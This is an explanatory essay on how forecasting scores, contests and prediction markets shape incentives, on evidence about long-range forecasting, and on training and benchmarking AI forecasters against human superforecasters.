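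In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up each forecaster's Peer scores, counts skipped questions as 0 and awards prize money in proportion to the square of the total. Squaring encourages people to answer every question and to answer early. It also makes gambling more attractive, because an even chance of totaling 0 or 200 earns more on average than a certain 100. Metaculus therefore describes the method as "essentially proper" only when a tournament has enough independent questions. To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for an initial period on many tournament questions.

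*A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) describes how Good Judgment Open scored forecasters at the time, though the site may have changed the rule since. Each day, the site subtracted the median Brier score from the forecaster's own. It then added up the differences and divided by the number of days the question had been open, so days without a forecast counted as 0. A side effect was that bad forecasters got better scores by starting late. Someone who gave 25% to an event that happened could halve the penalty by waiting until the second day of a two-day question.

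Scores that compare forecasters also discourage them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of Metaculus' ten top-ranked forecasters had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top forecaster said they had been commenting less after realizing that it was better for them not to share, especially in tournaments with prize money. As a result, the crowd's forecast can be less accurate even if every member reports honestly.

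### Contests that pay only the winner

A contest can use a proper score and still reward dishonesty if it gives a prize only to the person with the best score. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one event and two forecasters. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they should expect a worse Brier score, but they would win whenever the event happened, which they think has an 80% chance.

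Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, runs a yearly contest to predict the games of a US college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modeled what his competitors were likely to submit as well as who would win each game, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. Sempere and Lawsen tested how much such tactics help by simulating a five-question contest between 30 ordinary forecasters and one who knew the true probabilities. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of the forecasts. The advantage from distorting a single forecast shrank considerably in contests of about ten questions or more.

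Adding more questions doesn't always make honest reporting the best way to win a forecasting contest, though many people have assumed it would. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, one forecaster knows that each event has, say, a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. With at least 32 events, the expert has a better chance of winning by reporting 70% every time than by staying close to 90%. The expert is so far ahead that the main danger is an unlucky run, and cautious forecasts limit the damage. Contests can therefore make strong forecasters hold back, as well as making weak ones exaggerate. But Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and is sufficiently unsure what the other will report.

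A lottery can restore the incentive to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues propose giving each of n forecasters a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n)·(own score − average score of the others)

where each score is 1 minus the Brier score. In their two-person example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by being honest and 49.4% by reporting 95%. These figures also show the drawback, which is that on a single question the lottery barely favors the better forecaster. With many independent questions, the organizers can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. No method without some element of chance can give everyone a strict incentive to be honest.

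### How a broad concern becomes a question

A model in training has to answer every question its trainers give it, so it can't raise its average score by skipping the uncertain ones. The people who write the questions, or the programs that now write some of them, choose what it forecasts.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has described a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions precise enough to score are often not the ones that matter most to the people who need forecasts. His best-known results come from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, explains that the organizers wanted rapid feedback on accuracy, so they picked questions that would resolve soon. They also chose events that their question writers considered between 10% and 90% likely, such as the possible fall of the Assad regime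 in 2013. Asking whether over 100 million people would die in a nuclear war the next day would have been useless for comparing forecasters, because nearly everyone would have got it right.

On more than 400 such questions, Tetlock's team had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. This is strong evidence about questions of that kind, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. Nassim Taleb and others had rejected the research as a way of assessing extreme risks. In reply, Tetlock and colleagues accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and say nobody knows at what point they stop helping. But they argue that small events can be early signs of large ones. For example, a good forecast of naval skirmishes in the South China Sea could help warn of a war between the United States and China.

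Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, an appeal for questions about 2026, shows how writers narrow a concern. It rejects "Will Congress do a good job?" and suggests asking whether Congress' approval rating will be above 40% on December 1. It says that naming the New York Times approval tracker and using its first update after that date would be better still. Naming the tracker barely changes the question and only prevents arguments about which poll to use. Asking about approval, however, replaces a judgment about Congress with a fact about public opinion, and a legislature can do unpopular things that turn out well.

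Writers can also choose a measure that doesn't track the outcome they care about. The Foresight Exchange, a prediction market dating from the 1990s, had a question about whether the US government would collapse by 2025. One accepted sign of collapse was gold reaching $2,500 an ounce. In 2021, Astral Codex Ten asked why the market still put the chance of collapse at 20%, and suggested that traders might really be forecasting the price of gold, which was then about $1,700. Gold passed $2,500 in August 2024, although the government had not collapsed.

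The rewards for writing questions don't necessarily favor important ones. Metaculus ranks question writers by how many forecasters their questions attract. A writer with 20 questions that each draw 200 forecasters in a year scores 20. This measures interest, which may not match importance. But it treats distant questions fairly, because a question can earn its writer credit every year that people forecast on it, long before it resolves.

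Even when a benchmark includes long-term questions, its early results come mostly from short-term ones. ForecastBench asks about periods from a week to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term questions and questions based on data series, such as stock prices and temperatures. It adds that no benchmark tests whether a forecaster can work out what to ask. Good Judgment has an interest in saying this because it sells that service, but the skill would be hard to score, since a Brier score measures how well someone answered a question and doesn't measure whether the question was worth asking.

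In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner suggest using a cluster of small questions to address a large one. Nobody can score a general account of how a standoff with North Korea will turn out, but they can score forecasts of whether North Korea will test a missile this year and whether it will return to talks. A cluster covers more of the large question than any single small question could, and the results can show which of several broad views is predicting better. Someone still has to choose the small questions and decide how much each should count. If two analysts agree on every small forecast but disagree about what the forecasts imply for the standoff, no scoring rule can show which of them is right.

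## Why accuracy about the distant future is hard to reward

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest answer to a precise question about 2056 has the best expected score, but the forecaster has to wait thirty years for that score. By then the reward is worth much less, and the result comes too late to help them forecast better.

### What a delayed prize is worth

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar later because its owner can invest it in the meantime. If investments earn 5% a year, a prize of $100 that arrives in T years is worth

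100 / 1.05^T

today. The forecaster may also doubt that the sponsor will still exist. Forecasting platforms do close, as INFER's successor at RAND did. The last column of the table supposes that the sponsor has a 3% chance of disappearing each year.

| Years until payment | Value today of $100 | Value if the sponsor may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95.24 | $92.38 |
| 10 | $61.39 | $45.27 |
| 30 | $23.14 | $9.28 |
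| 100 | $0.76 | $0.04 |

In the earlier example, an afternoon of research raised a forecaster's expected payment by $9. If the payment comes in 30 years, few people would give up the afternoon, because that $9 is worth $2.08 today, or about 84 cents after allowing for the chance that the sponsor disappears.

A sponsor can offset the discounting by investing the prize money now and paying out whatever it has grown to. At 5% a year, $100 becomes $432 in thirty years. This doesn't help a forecaster who needs the money sooner or expects to die before the payout.

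Slow feedback is a separate problem, and larger prizes don't solve it. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can adjust. Someone who makes 30-year forecasts may see only one batch resolve before retiring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give slow feedback as one reason forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to assessing threats to humanity's survival. Another is that short-term events that indicate how the long run will go are hard to find.

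### Why traders leave a wrong price alone

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 10 cents suggests traders think the event has about a 10% chance. When a price is wrong, better-informed people can profit by trading against it, and their trades move it toward the right value.

They will only do this if the trade earns more than they could get elsewhere. Suppose a contract on an event ten years away costs 10 cents, and a trader knows that the true probability is 2%. The trader could bet against the event by buying a "no" contract for 90 cents, which will pay 98 cents on average in ten years. But 90 cents invested at 5% would grow to $1.47. To match that return, the trader would have to get the "no" contract for less than

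0.98 / 1.05^10 ≈ $0.60

which means waiting until the "yes" price is above 40 cents. By the same reasoning, buying "yes" is worthwhile only below about 1.2 cents. At any price in between, the trader does better to stay out. The market could therefore show a 30% chance for years, even if many people knew that the right figure was 2%.

The same thing can happen over a few months. *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a blog post by the trading-tools company Quantcha, compares prices on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Nine months before the next Super Bowl, Polymarket's price implied a 10.5% chance that the Seattle Seahawks would win it, and Kalshi's implied 8.5%. If Kalshi's price was right, someone who bet against the team on Polymarket would pay 89.5 cents for a contract worth 91.5 cents on average, a gain of 2.2%. US government bonds, at the yield of about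 4.4% that Quantcha uses, would earn 3.3% over the same nine months.

Traders don't always have to wait for the outcome, because they can sell when the price moves. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a contract on whether global temperatures will rise by at least 2 degrees between 2021 and 2121. Someone buys "yes" for 50 cents, ten years of rapid warming convince other people that "yes" is more likely, and the buyer sells for 80 cents. The 60% return is only 4.8% a year, slightly less than an ordinary investment at 5% would have earned, even though the trader was right about the climate and sold at a good price.

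Selling early also depends on information arriving gradually. Most of the evidence about who will win the presidential election of 2100 will appear in 2099 and 2100, so a trader who buys now may have nothing to sell on for decades. And an early seller earns money by predicting what other traders will come to believe, which may not be the truth. (Some researchers have proposed self-resolving markets, which pay traders by later reports and never wait for an outcome.)

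### Investing the stakes and paying interest

A market can reduce the cost of waiting by investing everyone's stakes in an index fund, which holds shares in many companies, and paying the winners whatever the stakes have grown to. Traders then get the stock market's return as well as any profit from being right.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that this would be enough over a century. The investment removes the penalty for waiting, but a skilled trader could still earn more elsewhere. At 5% a year, money in the fund would grow to 131 times its original value in 100 years. A trader who also corrected a price that was 5% too low would end up with 138 times the original amount. Someone who used the same talent to find shares that returned 6% a year would have 339 times.

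The method could also distort some prices. A contract that pays if a worldwide depression occurs would pay in fund shares when those shares had lost much of their value, so traders would offer less for it than their beliefs imply. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be alive to collect on a correct "yes".

Kalshi pays interest on open positions instead. In October 2024 it announced a rate of 4.05% on both cash and positions. The rate has since fallen to 3.50%, according to Kalshi's help page. It can change at any time, and it is available only to eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. (Kalshi also has a temporary program that pays 7% on perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that follow the prices of things like Bitcoin and gold.)

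Interest can have a large effect on a long market. *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of Kalshi's markets, includes a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099 or his death, whichever comes first. In April 2026, "yes" cost about 11 cents. Someone certain that he wouldn't go could buy "no" for about 90 cents and make 10 cents. Without interest, this would beat government bonds at 4.4% only if the market resolved within about two and a half years. Interest at 3.5% would extend that to about twelve years, but the market could stay open for 73 years.

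Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* makes the optimistic case for Kalshi's policy of paying interest. Without interest, traders as a group break even before fees and lose money after them, because every dollar one trader wins is a dollar another loses. Buying random stocks earns about 7% a year on average. Kalshi's current interest rate closes half of that gap, although stocks are riskier.

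Polymarket pays 4% a year only on markets it selects. It funds the payments itself, saying they are meant "to keep long-term pricing accurate." In March 2026 it had selected 13 markets, all political. Nine were due to end by the start of 2027 and the other four concerned the 2028 US presidential election, so a market about 2040 would not have qualified for the payments.

Quantcha argues that interest payments explain which of Polymarket's long markets attract large sums. In the market on J. D. Vance winning the 2028 presidential election, which paid interest, it took about $600,000 to move the price by a tenth of a percentage point. In the Seahawks market, which paid no interest, $30,000 would have bought every "no" contract on offer. But presidential elections also attract far more traders than one football team does, and Polymarket may have chosen to pay interest on markets that were already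 popular. A comparison of similar markets before and after Polymarket began paying interest would be more convincing.

Metaculus forecasters compete mainly for points, medals and tournament prizes, so they don't have to tie up their money. The site awards separate medals for questions lasting one, two, five, ten or more years, so that people who are good at long forecasts don't have to compete with those who answer only short ones. This makes long-term skill visible, but forecasters must still wait ten years for a ten-year medal, so those who want recognition soon will do better with one-year questions.

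### Using a short-run record instead

Another approach is to ask people who have forecast the near future well about the distant future. Astral Codex Ten suggests using Metaculus' records to find them, and says that this isn't perfect but might be better than nothing. The approach depends on the same people being good at both kinds of forecasting.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides some evidence of this difficulty. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, took part. They answered 172 questions, some extending to 2100, about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Because the organizers couldn't wait for the distant outcomes, they also rewarded predictions about what other participants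 would say.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

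The two groups had similar overall scores, but some of their forecasts differed greatly. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
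| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Someone deciding which group to trust about 2100 would therefore choose differently based on the AI questions than on the climate questions.

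Individual participants didn't beat the very simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it was no better than extending the trend.

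The Institute then compared participants' accuracy over the first three years with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters were about as worried about the rest of the century as the less accurate ones.

Given this result, nobody can cite the tournament as evidence that the best forecasters think the danger is small, or that they think it is large. The result leaves open whether short-run skill helps with long-run questions, because it compares that skill with people's beliefs about 2100, and nobody yet knows how accurate those beliefs are.

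Skill could even matter a great deal and still be uncorrelated with the size of the estimate. Suppose the right probability for some catastrophe is 5%. Half of the poor forecasters say 1% and the other half say 9%, while the good forecasters all say 5%. Both groups average 5%, so the correlation is zero, even though only the good forecasters gave the right probability.

The measure of skill is also rough, because a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which weakens any real correlation. Nearly all participants were also much more skilled than the public, and the effects of skill are hard to detect among people who have similar amounts of it.

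More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The Institute can then compare people's accuracy over three years with their accuracy over eight. That will be a better test of whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges, though 2100 will still be 70 years away.

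### Forecasts from decades ago

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from old forecasts, even though their outcomes are already known and can be checked without a long wait.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources gave substantially different figures, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

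Few forecasters had said how confident they were. Their forecasts usually couldn't be compared with those of a simple method, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser also found that even the best-known studies had apparently never gone back to check their own forecasts. People who expect nobody to check their forecasts have little reason to try hard, so these records may understate what forecasters could do with better incentives.

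The closest he found to a good study was Philip Tetlock's work, which included some 25-year forecasts that hadn't yet resolved. They have now resolved, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

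The table shows average Brier scores (lower is better). The "base rate" rows show what someone would have scored by always forecasting the percentage of such changes that later occurred. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody knew those percentages at the time.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
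| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell with time, but both groups still beat the base rate after 25 years. Experts on nuclear proliferation kept an advantage throughout, while experts on borders never had one. Over 25 years, the proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others.

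This is some of the best evidence that people can forecast decades ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they say the result came from "easy questions in a placid period of history." Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only three countries changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

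The forecasting questions overlapped, which limits how much the proliferation experts' lead at both 5 and 25 years shows that short-run skill carries over. Pakistan's 1998 tests made "yes" the correct answer for the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year forecasts from 1997, so anyone who foresaw them improved all three scores. A stronger study would compare early forecasts of some events with later forecasts of different ones.

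Larger collections of forecasts cover shorter periods. The pseudonymous researcher niplav examined two sets of about 45,000 predictions each, from the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, made between one day and ten years ahead. Predictions made earlier were generally less accurate, but the results differed between the two sets. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight Metaculus questions with forecasts from five years before they resolved.

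Tetlock and colleagues could also compare forecasters' records with their views about the distant future, because in 1997 they had asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years, within 25 years and in the next century. Proliferation experts said 5% for 10 years and 11% for 25, while the other participants said 13% and 18%. No such attack had occurred by 2022, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' estimates for the next century were almost the same, at 40% and 42%, so in this case the experts' better record doesn't help to choose between them.

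The experts' better score on nuclear war is also fragile. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Twenty-five years without a nuclear attack had an 89% chance of happening if the experts' estimate was right and an 82% chance if the others' was, so those years provided very little evidence about which group was closer to the truth.

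## Training AI forecasters on questions that resolve

A language model can practice forecasting on elections that are already over, as long as its training data doesn't include the results. If the data ends in 2024, trainers can ask the model about events in 2025 and score its answers immediately, whereas a person forecasting an election has to wait for the result.

This solves the problem of slow feedback only for short-term forecasts. Training a model this way to forecast ten years ahead would require leaving the last ten years out of its training data, but developers want their models to have recent information.

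### Turning old news into practice questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on questions that other models had written from news articles. The process works like this:

1. A language model reads an article and writes up to three questions that the article answers, such as who Ukraine's next prime minister will be.
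2. A second model discards questions that the article doesn't clearly answer, keeps the best one from each article, and rewrites any wording that gives the answer away.
3. The forecasting model receives the question and up to five passages from older articles, none published less than a month before the resolution date.
4. It makes eight forecasts, each consisting of a short answer and the probability that this answer is right.
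5. Another small model compares each answer with the one in the article, and a formula turns the result and the stated probability into a reward.
6. GRPO makes the words of the higher-scoring forecasts more likely.

Later information is hard to hide. More than 40% of the questions that reached the rewriting step contained the answer. Search engines also leak later information because websites update old pages without changing the date, so Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of the news instead. When they trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing the leaks, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier analyses, casts doubt on studies that use resolved questions to show that AI matches the best human forecasters, because many of these studies report leaks.

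### What the filters keep

The table shows how many questions Chandak and colleagues had left after each stage. They started with about 248,000 articles.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Questions written | 744,963 |
| The article clearly gives the answer | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Wording doesn't reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Answer is of a suitable type | 62,279 |
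| Resolved in 2024 or later | 52,183 |

The fifth stage removed questions with numerical answers and cut the set by more than half. It would have removed a question about next year's unemployment rate but could have kept one about who will run the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Nearly 45% of the answers in the final set are people's names and another 20% are places. The questions also tend to assume that something will happen, because each one comes from an article reporting that it did. A model asked who will become prime minister gets less practice at predicting whether there will be a new one.

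*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a stricter pipeline built by the forecasting company FutureSearch. It is meant for testing forecasters rather than training them, but training would require similar filters. FutureSearch started with 2,500 "seeds", mostly news articles. AI agents with web search turned these into 14,073 questions with precise resolution criteria. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the total.

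A question passed vetting only if one agent rated it "great" as a test of forecasting skill, another rated it "great" for clarity, and a third was more than 95% confident that an AI agent could find the answer. No agent checked whether the answer would matter to anyone. FutureSearch wanted consequential questions and chose its seeds accordingly, but it listed timely resolution as a primary quality of a good question and usefulness for decisions as a secondary one.

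The pipeline restricts the time horizon most severely, because every question had to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Five hundred of the seeds were explanations of how much revenue large American companies would earn in 2030 and 2035, but even these could only lead to questions that resolved in that window.

Requiring questions to resolve also changes what they are about. FutureSearch told the agents that one measurable event can sometimes stand in for a larger one. For example, they could replace a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. They could depart from the original question if this produced a better one. One of the surviving questions about the 2025 climate summit is whether its main decisions will contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels". That is easy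 to check, but whether countries sign such a phrase doesn't determine whether they burn less coal.

It is harder to say which subjects the filters remove. FutureSearch reports that 22.5% of the surviving questions concern regulation and policy actions, 11.7% economics and markets, and 10% court cases, but it gives no such breakdown for the 12,574 questions that dropped out. Even with that breakdown, a comparison would understate the effect, because the agents were told to propose only resolvable questions. A better study would ask people to read the same articles and write down what they most want to know, then count how many of those questions survive each stage.

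Chandak and colleagues tested whether filtering the training questions improves the model's forecasts. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions produced better forecasts than training on 30,000 from which they had removed only the leaks. Developers therefore have a good reason to filter strictly, regardless of which questions the filters exclude.

A short horizon can also teach a model lessons that don't hold over longer periods. About 71% of FutureSearch's questions resolved as "no". Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always did, because such institutions are slow. A model trained on these questions would correctly learn to expect delay. If it applied this expectation to the next ten years, it could badly underestimate how many of the plans will go ahead, and no question in the set would reveal the mistake.

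### Rewarding the answer and the confidence

The formula in step 5 has to reward both good answers and honest probabilities. Chandak and colleagues began with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If the model says its answer has probability q of being right, it earns

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right

−q² if the answer is wrong

This is the same reward that Damani and colleagues had used in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) to train models to state their confidence in short answers on other subjects. If the answer really has probability p of being right, the model's expected reward is

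p² − (q − p)²

As with the ordinary Brier score, a model gets the highest average reward by reporting its true confidence, but that reward is very small when the question is hard. Suppose the most likely candidate for a job has a 10% chance of getting it. Identifying that candidate and reporting 10% confidence earns only 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. The model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

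Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding a point for every correct answer, which changes the expected reward to

p + p² − (q − p)²

Naming the 10% candidate is now worth 0.11, eleven times as much as before, and giving an honest probability is still the best strategy because the last term hasn't changed. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and the forecasts became more accurate. Models rewarded only for correct answers were so overconfident that they scored below the zero a model would get by never expressing any confidence.

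The combined reward encourages guessing, as ordinary marking does, but it also requires the model to give the probability that its guess is right. A user who sees a name with a 10% probability is better informed than one who sees "Unknown", but a user who sees only the name is worse off.

### What carried over to other questions

The finished model, OpenForecaster-8B, had also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Chandak and colleagues tested it on 302 open-ended questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets they hadn't used for training. It had a better Brier-style score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size, although some larger models named the right answer more often. On 449 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. These results are good for a small model, but it could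 read news from up to a month before each event, so they are weak evidence of how well it would forecast years ahead.

Forecasting skill didn't carry over easily even between two kinds of short-term question. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised the Brier-style score on other open-ended questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final model was trained on both. If changing the format makes this much difference, training on next month's news may not improve judgments about the next century.

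Calibration carried over better. After training on forecasts, the model's stated confidence was also closer to its accuracy on SimpleQA's factual questions, GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. This suggests the model learned something general about judging its own answers. A developer could use the stated confidence to reduce hallucinations, for example by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

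However, all three tests have answer keys, and nobody can measure calibration on questions whose answers never become known. The improvement may extend to such questions, and it would be surprising if it were limited to questions with answer keys, but these tests can't confirm that it extends further.

### Consistency checks

There is one kind of error that researchers can detect without waiting for an outcome. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the United States will have a recession before 2028, and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. Exactly one of these things will happen, so the probabilities should satisfy

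P(A) + P(not A) = 1

The model's probabilities for a recession and for no recession add up to 1.15. A trader could sell it a $1 contract on each outcome at those prices, collect $1.15, and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened. At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more, and we can tell this before anyone knows whether there will be a recession.

Other checks work similarly. A model should give the same probability when someone rewords the question, and it shouldn't give two events occurring together a higher probability than it gives either event. Because these checks don't require a known outcome, researchers can already apply them to forecasts about 2100.

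Passing consistency checks doesn't make a forecast right. A model that gives a recession a 90% chance and no recession a 10% chance is consistent, but so is one that reverses the two numbers. A model that answers 50% to every question also passes the check that the two probabilities add up to 100%. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier work by Paleka and colleagues in which more consistent models also tended to be more accurate on questions that had resolved. That makes the checks useful for comparing models. But training a model to be consistent might not make it accurate, since it could learn to make its wrong forecasts consistent with each other.

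OpenForecaster-8B was not rewarded for consistency, so any improvement in consistency would be a side effect of learning to forecast. Chandak and colleagues tested it with Paleka's ten consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028. They report in their main text that it was 44% more consistent when measured by what a trader could gain from its contradictions, and 19% more consistent by a statistical measure. But their detailed results for the ten checks show average improvements of only 15% and 4%.

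Results for individual rules were mixed. Violations of the rule about two events happening together fell by 75% on the trading measure, but violations of the simplest rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1, rose by 46% on that measure and 37% on the other. Training on short-term outcomes may have made the longer-term forecasts somewhat more coherent, but it didn't teach the model to make the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

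### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best AI forecasters in 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions that resolve. Most of the evidence comes from two projects that compare these groups in quite different ways.

FutureEval is a series of tournaments on Metaculus. A team of ten "Pros", whom Metaculus chose for their forecasting records, competes with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built around language models. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on separate questions, so a bot can't make the team through lucky forecasts on the questions used to compare the teams. In the score below, 0 means a tie and a negative number means the Pros did better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the Pros gave it.

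| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between the teams is tiny. Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. Individual people still have a slight edge, with Pros taking the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone together. But the number of Pros in the top ten fell from nine in the spring to six in the summer.

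A tie on this many questions does not rule out a real difference. In the spring tournament, described in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the margin of error ran from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Typical questions were about how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter or what gasoline would cost in April, and all the questions resolved within a few months.

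A bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

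The other project is ForecastBench. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead on it. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often need more judgment than questions about data series. The Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time because the superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024.

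Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* builds on that weakness, pointing out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. It also notes that some market questions need little judgment, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. These are fair criticisms of the benchmark, even though Good Judgment sells human forecasts. Its other argument, that Metaculus's Pros had always beaten the bots "by a large margin", is out of date after the two 2026 tournaments.

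Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are forecasting at all. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous researcher Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would do by submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. After allowing for the number of entries tested, Dominus found none that did demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but the superforecasters had also seen the prices, and their result is based on only 57 resolved questions.

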